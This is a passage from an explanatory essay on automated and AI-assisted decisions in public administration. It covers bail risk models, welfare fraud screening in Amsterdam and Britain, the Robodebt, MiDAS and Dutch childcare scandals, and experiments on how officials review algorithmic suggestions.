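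They then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, missed court appearances fell by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, with no more missed appearances, the number of people jailed fell by up to 41.9 percent. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose behaviour was on record, and have the model pick which of them to jail until the share of defendants jailed matched that of the strict judges. This method doesn't require guessing how jailed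 defendants would have behaved, but it can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did.

To simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. If judges were responding to something in the courtroom that wasn't in the records, such as a defendant's threats, the simulation would make the model look better than it is. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the model's ranking exactly, although real judges can ignore it.

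The study is strong evidence that judges were poor at ranking defendants by risk, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the model. Its first result has the same limit as the comparison with random reviews. It holds the number of people in jail fixed, so it cannot show whether that number was right. The simulation also did not count the harm to someone who loses a job and a home while waiting for trial.

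### Better predictions or more staff?

An agency can reach more of the people it is looking for by improving its predictions or by screening more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two by how much each raises the share of the worst-off who are screened. Its "prediction-access ratio" is the gain from a small increase in the number of people screened divided by the gain from an equally small increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. If the ratio is 2, the agency should choose extra screening unless it costs more than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

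In their mathematical model, better prediction is most valuable at the two extremes. An agency that predicts no better than chance gains a lot from its first usable model, and an agency with nearly perfect predictions and just enough staff gains from removing the last errors. Most real programmes are in between. When a model explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variation (R²) and the agency cannot screen more people than the number in need, a small increase in screening helps at least as much as an equal improvement in R², and far more when staff are very scarce.

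The researchers tested this on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then had it predict how long people who became unemployed in 2015 would stay out of work. It explained 15 percent of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 percent of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. By screening the 10 percent of jobseekers predicted to stay unemployed longest, an office would reach 28 percent of these cases, almost three times as many as by choosing people at random. With enough staff to screen 25 percent, it would reach 56 percent. To reach three quarters, it would have to screen about 40 percent.

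A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper, reduced the share of people found by only 1 to 8 percent. An office might reasonably prefer it, since caseworkers could explain it to jobseekers and the money saved could pay for more appointments.

These results depend on an assumption that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues state: screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable when an agency offers something people want, such as job counselling, and in those cases more capacity is a good substitute for accuracy. It is not reasonable for a fraud investigation. In the example of 10,000 claims, suppose the office doubled its staff and the next 1,000 reviews found errors 15 percent of the time. The office would catch 150 more errors but also investigate 850 more people whose claims were correct, which is worthwhile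 only if *b* is more than about 5.7 times *c*.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, staff decide whether to investigate the application. In an investigation, officials may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. Its Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information, left out nationality and gender, and flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

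The city took more care than most. It commissioned impact assessments, gave journalists the code, and consulted a council of residents and interest groups, which advised it in March 2022 to stop. But the training data came from past investigations, and staff had labelled more than half of those applications as worth investigating, whereas they flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population under the existing process. The label was also partly a matter of opinion, so the model learned what officials found suspicious as well as which applications were wrong.

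Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version of the city's model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, in a test with no consequences for applicants. The city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared. When the city used the model on all incoming applications in the summer of 2023, new biases appeared, mostly in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men.

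Wrong flags can also be measured in different ways. According to the city's figures, the original model flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who needed none. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (40 percent) than for non-Dutch ones (33 percent). Both results are possible because staff had labelled a larger share of the non-Dutch applications as worth investigating. When that share differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both measures, so the city had to choose. It chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

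Accounts of the model's usefulness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot led to more investigations, but that the share of them that found a problem barely changed. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The pilot can't show which account is right, because the model replaced the old process completely and left no group of applications for comparison. The city would have had an answer if it had kept sending a random sample of applications through the old process.

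The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the project, had given another reason: the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. His argument seems better, since no process could guarantee the absence of unintended discrimination, and the old process was also biased, against women. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check is marked "out of use" but still includes the city's original claim that the model judges applications better than staff.

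### Reviewing Universal Credit claims

DWP is now testing a model for similar work on a far larger scale. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes, and since 2022 DWP has selected claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The claimant must send in evidence and attend an interview that usually takes around 90 minutes (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, *Targeted Case Reviews*, 2023). DWP suspends the benefits of people who do not take part.

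In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that a machine learning model was helping to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says staff still make every payment decision. It will not disclose some of the model's criteria, because people could use them to avoid detection. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab, based at York Law School, object that only 21 percent of reviews find an error, so most people who are reviewed go through the process unnecessarily.

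The figure itself is not in doubt. It matches DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which covers the period up to March 2025, and the last column here follows from DWP's counts:

| Financial year | Reviews completed | Share finding an error | Reviews do good only if *b* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | 2.2 times *c* |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% | 3.2 times *c* |
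| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | 3.9 times *c* |

The dispute is about what the share means. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) compared the 20 percent with a random sample of claims, in which DWP found errors 24 percent of the time. On the face of it, DWP would have found more errors by choosing claims at random. An MP had raised the same problem in 2023, when both rates were about 30 percent. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* quotes an official's reply that AI could achieve a "higher hit rate".

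DWP answers that the two rates are not comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10 pence or more, while targeted reviews look for large ones. This is a fair point. *b* is much bigger for an error of £2,000 than for one of 10 pence, so a method that finds fewer but larger errors could be better. DWP could show this by publishing the value of the errors found per review under both methods.

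The programme has returned less money than DWP had hoped. According to CPAG's *DWP's targeted case review*, its budgets for the three years came to £443 million. By March 2025 it had saved an estimated £581 million, or £1.31 for each pound budgeted. The return rises to £2.64 if we include the future overpayments that DWP believes it has prevented, but that estimate depends on how long they would have continued. Schofield, DWP's permanent secretary at the time, told MPs that the department had initially expected a return of seven to one. The programme was still hiring for most of this period, so its return may improve.

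None of these sums includes the claimants' time. In 2024–25 about 736,000 reviews found nothing wrong. If each involved the usual interview, people with correct claims spent about 1.1 million hours being interviewed, plus the time they spent gathering documents.

For some people, a review does much more harm than taking up their time. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose doctor had told DWP that she was a suicide risk. Her first review led to a demand for nearly £2,000, so it was not a false alarm, although a complaints body found that DWP had given her wrong advice. DWP opened another review less than three months later, and a third in November 2026. It has since apologised and told her that there will be no more reviews. A model that estimates only the chance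 of an error would rank her claim the same as any other with that chance, although reviewing hers does far more harm.

These figures come from reviews up to March 2025, so they are only a baseline for the new model. A machine learning model that DWP has used against fraud since 2022 gives some idea of what to expect. It flags suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit and was about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk, but it also referred too many older people and non-UK nationals for review. Of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, DWP had enough data to check only age, so it could not tell whether disabled people were affected too. In a letter to Parliament, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. It believes its wider controls on advances prevented far more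 fraud indirectly.

DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, says the department will consider alternatives if the new model does not perform as expected, so that decision depends partly on what DWP expects. Its target for reviews in 2024–25 was to find errors in 24 percent of cases, the same rate as in its random sample.

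## What went wrong in the best-known failures, and do human officials do better?

When DWP reviews a correct claim, the claimant loses time but should keep the benefit. But in the three best-known failures of automated welfare, agencies accused people of fraud or of owing money, and made them pay. People often cite these cases in arguments about AI in government, although only the Dutch one involved a model that learned from data, and that model did not decide anyone's claim.

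### Robodebt

Australia reduces a person's unemployment benefit according to what they earn each fortnight. From 2004 the welfare agency compared its records with annual incomes held by the Tax Office. The comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, but officials only had the staff to investigate the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest.

In July 2016 the Australian government began replacing this process with a scheme later known as Robodebt. The software sent letters to people whose records did not match. If they did not enter their earnings for each fortnight, it spread their annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

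An example with simplified rules shows how this creates debts. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn A$150 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She owes nothing. But her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average, and a person with that income should get only

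600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175

The software therefore concludes that the agency overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and it bills her for A$5,525.

Averaging also bills some people for less than they owe. Suppose a man claims for 13 fortnights while hiding earnings of A$1,000 in each, and earns nothing for the rest of the year. He owes A$5,525. The software averages his income to A$500 a fortnight and bills him for A$2,275, less than half as much as the woman who did nothing wrong.

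People could correct the calculation if they still had their payslips, but some of the debts went back further than the Tax Office tells Australians to keep records. The scheme shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. It could issue 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as officials had previously investigated in a year.

The ombudsman examined the scheme in April 2017 and recommended clearer letters, a reassessment of existing debts and a full evaluation before any expansion, but the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and in May 2020 it promised to repay 470,000 of them. A settlement worth A$1.872 billion followed in 2021, including A$751 million in repayments. That was nearly as much as the A$785 million the scheme had recovered by September 2019, at a cost of A$606 million. A senator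 read letters to a parliamentary committee from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving notices. The royal commission that reported in 2023 called Robodebt a "costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms".

### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefit, and treated the affected claimants as fraudsters. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS software could accuse a claimant, find them guilty and start collecting the money without an official reading the file.

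The software looked for conflicts between claims and employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked for part of a quarter appeared to have earned money while unemployed. The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest. Some people faced fines of up to $100,000, according to Magesh and colleagues.

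*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Michigan's system accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93 percent of the time. Magesh and colleagues put the number of people falsely accused at more than 20,000. The counts differ because the 93 percent comes from the state's first review, which covered only about 22,000 cases. Officials had some part in other fraud findings from the same period, and the state later judged more than two in five of those wrong as well. Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings, refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

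Michigan had reason to look for fraud. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 percent of unemployment benefits paid in the United States during the pandemic, about $100 billion, went to fraudulent claims. But a conflict between two records is weak evidence of fraud, and a person's failure to answer a question they may not have seen is even weaker evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

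The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. Under a 2005 law with no hardship exception, the tax administration reclaimed the whole benefit from parents who had not paid their share or had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature. Bills could reach tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this practice for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that officials had been free to consider whether full repayment was proportionate.

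Enforcement became harsher in 2013, after news that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants collect about €4 million in other benefits. A new anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and assumed, without any figures to support this, that 80 percent of a suspect agency's clients were guilty. In its most notorious case, a judge had already found no fraud at an agency in Eindhoven, and visits to 16 of the agency's childminders turned up nothing. In April 2014 the authorities still classed 317 of the agency's clients, almost all of them with dual nationality, as fraudsters.

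The tax administration also used a risk model that was trained on past cases and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the applications that scored high, so the model helped determine whom they examined. What happened to those people then depended on the law and the officials' decisions.

Between 2005 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each.

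### Were these failures of AI?

The three cases have some causes in common, but not all:

| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or harsh rule | Debts based on averages had no legal basis | Penalty of four times the disputed sum | Full repayment for small mistakes |
| Reversed burden of proof | Recipients had to find old payslips | No reply could mean a finding of fraud | Officials presumed that most clients of suspect agencies were guilty |
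| Bad data matching | Annual income against fortnightly benefit | Quarterly wages against weekly benefit | Not a main cause |
| No human review | Yes | Yes, in the fully automatic cases | No, officials made the decisions |
| Discriminatory risk model | No | Not a known cause | Yes, it used nationality |

Defenders of AI often say that these were failures of policy and management, and the evidence mostly supports this. Robodebt's calculation can be done on a pocket calculator, and the scheme's first version, in 2015, was a manual programme. Every debt would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done all the averaging by hand. In the Netherlands, officials began making the wrongful accusations years before the anti-fraud drive of 2013.

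However, this explanation leaves out the work needed to carry out a bad policy. Under Australia's old process, officials investigated only about one discrepancy in 15, partly because investigations took up the agency's time. Robodebt moved most of that work to the recipients, so the agency could pursue almost everyone. People devised the policy, but without the software the government could hardly have applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

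A more capable system would have prevented some of the harm. It could have asked employers for payslips, or detected that a job ended the week before a claim began. This would have prevented many of the false debts in Australia and Michigan, where the software lacked facts that were available. A language model that read both sides' explanations might also have separated honest mistakes from fraud. But it could not have helped a Michigan worker who never saw the questionnaire, and it would have had no power to reduce the penalty.

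In the Netherlands, a model that was more accurate at finding mistakes might have made things worse, because it would have found more parents with a missing signature, and each of them would have had to repay everything. Under the Dutch rule, the benefit of reviewing a wrong claim, *b*, was often negative, and in those cases no level of accuracy could justify a review.

A lawyer employed by the Dutch tax administration warned it in 2017 that it was acting unlawfully, but the policy did not change. In Australia, a Senate committee pointed out that the department collected more money when people found it harder to prove their income. A capable system could perhaps have warned both agencies that they were acting unlawfully, but an agency with that kind of incentive can ignore a warning from software as easily as one from a lawyer.

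### Where the 44 percent comes from

Officials may also do the work badly when agencies leave it to them. Magesh and colleagues write that 44 percent of denials of food stamps, the main American food benefit, are incorrect. If that figure is right, a denial is only slightly more likely to be correct than incorrect.

In fiscal year 2022, states made at least one error in 44 percent of the cases in which they denied, ended or suspended a household's benefit, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the states that run the programme. The figure counts procedural errors as well as wrong decisions, so it can include cases in which the state made the right decision but sent a late or unclear notice or failed to follow the required steps.

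The overall error rate for the following year was 44.5 percent, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17 percent of cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Another 2 percent were classed as "insufficient". Ho and colleagues correctly describe the overall rate as covering denials that were improper or lacked adequate notice.

One wrong decision in six is still a poor record for a programme that feeds people. The procedural errors matter too. States sent no notice in 7 percent of cases, and a household that doesn't know why its benefit stopped will struggle to appeal. The overall error rate has nearly doubled since 2016, when it was 23 percent.

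It also misses some failures. As FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, points out, an applicant who cannot get through to a caseworker for the compulsory interview counts as properly denied. But FRAC mistakenly treats a state's rate as the share of eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, which exaggerates the problem for the same reason as before.

FRAC's account of incentives is more convincing. The federal government also measures payment errors, meaning benefits paid in the wrong amount, and from 2027 it will make states pay up to 15 percent of benefit costs depending on their error rates. USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, above the 6 percent threshold. A state that denied every application would have no payment errors, and there is no comparable charge for wrongful denials. A state trying to reduce its payment errors could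 therefore hit the target by refusing more people, whether it buys software or relies entirely on caseworkers.

### Other human errors

Magesh and colleagues also report error rates of 20 to 40 percent in the US Labor Department's compensation scheme for injured federal workers. The range appears to come from *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. When the scheme reviewed six of its district offices in 2006, more than 20 percent of payments in five of them were inaccurate or lacked documents to support the amount, and in one the rate was 43 percent. These figures are two decades old and cover errors in payments, not wrongful refusals. They also include payments that may have been correct but that nobody could check. An internal audit that counted inaccurate and undocumented payments separately found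 calculation errors in about 14 percent of first payments and missing evidence in another 14 percent.

An agency can know as little about its officials' error rate as about its software's. The scheme paid one man for nearly 13 years after he had gone back to work, although he repeatedly reported this. Another claimant spent four years trying to stop it from deducting the wrong insurance premiums, and it then refunded the money twice. Many of the district offices' 21 performance goals covered speed, but none covered preventing payment errors. The Labor Department, which disputed many of GAO's findings, officially estimated that only 0.04 percent of the money it paid out was improper.

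Stalcup (2002), in *Office Of Workers' Compensation Programs*, told Congress that about a quarter of appealed decisions in the same scheme were overturned or sent back because of problems with the original decision. People appeal when they think they have a case, so the rate for all decisions was probably lower. Appeals took an average of 7 months at one of the two appeal bodies and 18 months at the other, so those who won had often gone without money for a long time. A later GAO review of a different scheme, for nuclear weapons workers who had fallen ill, found inconsistencies in about 10 percent of claims, though some of these were only in letters.

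Error rates do not include the years that injured veterans spent waiting for their appeals. A correct decision does not help a veteran who dies before the ruling.

Officials also disagree with one another about similar cases. Magesh and colleagues call this "benefits roulette", because the result may depend more on which official gets the file than on what it contains. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study, found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. New York's strict and lenient bail judges are another example. In both courts, at least some judges must have been getting many cases wrong, even if nobody can say which ones.

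In fiscal year 2024 the food stamp error rate was 18 percent in Idaho and 82 percent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. This gap is weak evidence about caseworkers' individual judgement, because states also differ in their procedures, computers and staffing. But it does show that there is no single human error rate with which an agency can compare a machine.

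Officials plainly did better than MiDAS, but not well enough for an agency to assume that keeping them is the safe choice. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should find out whether people or software create the greater "risk of an erroneous deprivation", a phrase from the US Supreme Court's test for fair procedure. The published rates aren't directly comparable, because MiDAS's 93 percent is a share of fraud accusations and the 17 percent is a share of decisions to deny or stop a benefit. For a fair comparison, officials and the software would have to decide the same claims.

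### Scattered and correlated errors

Even if an official and a system made the same number of mistakes, the pattern of mistakes would differ. Officials tend to make scattered errors. One might misread a payslip, for example, while another is too strict about resignations. A system that applies a fixed rule makes correlated errors, because it treats all similar cases the same way.

Suppose officials get 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, and so does a system. The officials' mistakes are spread over all kinds of claim, while the system's all concern people with irregular work. An auditor who reads 100 files at random will find about ten mistakes in either case. Because the system's ten all involve irregular work, a programmer can correct the rule and search the database for the other 990 people. The officials' ten may have nothing in common, in which case the auditor would have to read the other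 9,900 files to find the rest.

Correlated errors are also easier to prove. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) notes that an algorithm's repeated decisions leave a pattern that outsiders can check. In one American case, a regulator compared applicants' results and showed that a company's hiring software was rejecting older people. But the people affected need access to the evidence. In the 120 resolved legal disputes Stewart examined, challengers with at least partial access to evidence won 93 percent of the time, while those with none won one case out of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not show that access causes the wins.

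On appeal, though, a second official is more likely to correct a mistake than a second run of the same system. If all 1,000 people whose cases officials got wrong asked for a second opinion, and the second official made independent mistakes at the same rate, about 100 would lose again. All 1,000 people whose cases the system got wrong would lose again if the agency ran those cases through the same system. A person who applies to several agencies that share the software or the faulty data may get the same wrong answer from each.

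Human and AI errors do not always follow distinct patterns. The Dutch officials made highly correlated errors because they all followed the same rule, and when the Council of State changed its mind, it undermined thousands of decisions. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, which makes their mistakes harder to trace.

Scattered error is worse for citizens when nobody is checking, because each person who loses looks merely unlucky, has no pattern to show a journalist or a court, and must appeal alone. It is also worse when fairness between similar people matters a lot, as in asylum cases. Correlated error is worse when the harm comes quickly and money cannot repair it, when one group suffers all of it, or when the agency has a reason not to look. Being able to correct a system's mistake all at once helps little if nobody does so for three years. At Robodebt's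 top speed, one month's delay could affect as many people as four years of the old investigations.

An agency can shorten that delay by having officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers, then comparing their decisions with the system's. If the system gets 1 percent of claims wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake. The official still has to recognise the mistake, and a sample this small could easily miss an error that affects only a few people in a thousand.

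## Does keeping a human in the decision protect citizens?

One way to catch a system's mistakes is to have officials decide a sample of claims independently and compare the results. The more familiar safeguard is to have an official check every output before it takes effect. That official is supposed to catch errors, use information the system lacks, hear the person affected, and take responsibility for the decision. Experiments can test how well officials do the first two, and their success varies widely with how the work is arranged.

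### The food-stamp chatbot experiment

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of the people who use it. The study recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps and other programmes. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, but they must apply the same complicated rules as the officials who do.

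Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. (Only elderly or disabled clients can.) The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors had found in real cases, so the test was harder than the caseworkers' usual work.

The researchers randomly assigned caseworkers to work alone or to see a suggested answer with every question. The suggestions appeared as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them in advance and chosen which would be wrong. This let them set each caseworker's chatbot to one of ten levels of accuracy, from 53 to 100 percent. Because they controlled the accuracy, the results will not go out of date as language models improve.

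| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points but saved them no time. Anyone who had copied those chatbots' answers would have scored at least 96 percent. Once a chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, further improvements in its accuracy helped caseworkers less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right.

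Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with one, caseworkers working alone were right 38 percent of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion were right 18.5 percent. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty. They cut it by about two-thirds on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers got right, but the exact size of that drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

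### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

These caseworkers showed both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and underreliance, the failure to follow correct machine advice. They could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70 percent of suggestions however accurate the chatbot was. A warning to trust the chatbot less might have reduced automation bias, but it would probably have increased underreliance.

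A little arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let *m* be the share of cases the system gets right, *d* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The reviewer corrects (1 − *m*) × *d* of all cases and spoils *m* × *f*, so the review improves accuracy only when

*d* / *f* > *m* / (1 − *m*)

Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is sufficiently more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right answer to a wrong one. The reviewer must be more than nine times as likely if the system is right 90 percent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99 percent of the time. On the 35 questions, caseworkers corrected 18.5 percent of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and changed 27 percent of its right ones to wrong answers. At those rates, their review would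 improve accuracy only if the chatbot was right less than about 41 percent of the time.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency more worried about wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals could have officials review only the refusals, so they could not overturn a correct approval.

Training may help people judge advice better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a military target, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in an algorithm's advice was better calibrated than that of members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think the cadets' training, which includes making decisions with AI, helps explain this, but they cannot prove it.

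Researchers disagree about whether expertise protects against automation bias. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, report that the bias affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as systems improve. They also found some evidence that officials follow recommendations selectively, when these confirm what they already suspected. The evidence in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is less discouraging. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work, whereas many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably hurrying.

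The food-stamp experiment falls in between. Its participants had four years' experience on average, but no client depended on their answers. Thirty-seven percent failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, and Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

People review much better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, an American court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company without a trial. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond, so court staff are often the only ones who check whether the company has proved its case. They handle as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each,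 although a file averages 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen requirements.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused 4 percent of them outright, for example because the company had sued too late, and should have awarded less money in 10 percent. The audit included a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, including six that it should have refused. Even without AI, human review had become little more than automatic approval.

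The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to check a file against each requirement. It recommends whether to treat the requirement as met and highlights the passages it relied on in the original documents. Before the tool shows a quotation, ordinary software confirms that the passage is in the file.

They then trained 66 law students, randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool, and gave each student 12 cases. Unaided students judged about 88 percent of the requirements correctly, and students with the tool about 94 percent. The tool also cut the time per requirement by a quarter. Accuracy rose most on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment, where it went from 78 to 88 percent. Accuracy hardly changed when students had to judge whether the company was asking for more money than it had originally claimed. Students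 with the tool caught 17 of the 18 requests that asked for too much, compared with 11 for unaided students, but they also rejected slightly more of the valid ones.

The tool alone was right about 93 percent of the time. Students who used it did better than the tool on six of the seven requirements tested, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Even to match such an accurate tool, the students must have been about a dozen times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overrule a right one. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have rejected, but they caught most of the tool's errors.

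The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and even those without the tool were much stricter than the court. Only a trial at the court could show whether staff with four minutes per case would gain more from the tool than the students did, or would stop opening the highlighted passages and approve whatever it recommends.

### A risk score for child protection

A trial in Colorado went further and measured what happened to the people affected. In one large county, groups of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomized by household whether the group could see a risk score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

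The score, from 1 to 20, estimated how likely a child was to be taken into foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not include information from the new report. The social workers could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Children whose social workers could see the score went on to have 29 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, though the true reduction could plausibly be from about 6 to 51 percent. The estimate comes from 3,431 children reported in the first year. Grimon and Mills chose this group after registering their analysis plan, but they found similar results for the full sample.

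With the score available, the groups chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families, or even more of the children with high scores. In their notes, they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether something in the family had changed, which suggests how they chose. Grimon and Mills think the score saved social workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on the new report.

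The score also appears to have reduced a racial disparity. Without it, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared with the score. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

No group of children had their cases decided by the score alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. They generously assumed that no child would have been worse off if the score had cancelled an investigation that social workers had ordered. Even so, social workers with the score seemed to do at least as well as the score alone, although the estimate is imprecise.

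### When the two do better together

Earlier research that Gosciak and colleagues cite found that people working with AI tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. The Colorado social workers probably avoided this because they knew what the caller had just reported, which the score did not reflect. The law students had no extra information, but they could check a highlighted passage much faster than they could have found it.

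The food-stamp caseworkers had neither advantage, because the chatbot answered the same question from the same facts and the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. A caseworker with the policy manual open might catch more errors. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word so that users can check it. An explanation in the model's own words is a poor substitute for a quotation. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

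Where a machine is much better than people at a task, Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring officials from changing its output. This makes sense for a narrow task such as adding up months of insurance. If the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer improves the results only by being more than 99 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer, and hardly any reviewer could be. But the agency has to know that the system is that accurate on the claims the agency handles. An official who cannot intervene also cannot act on information the system was never given, such as the fact that an employer entered the wrong reason for a dismissal.

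### Can a safeguard make a bad system look safe?

Human review can also do harm by reassuring people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, so the rules both permit agencies to use flawed systems and shift the blame from the leaders who bought them to the staff who operate them.

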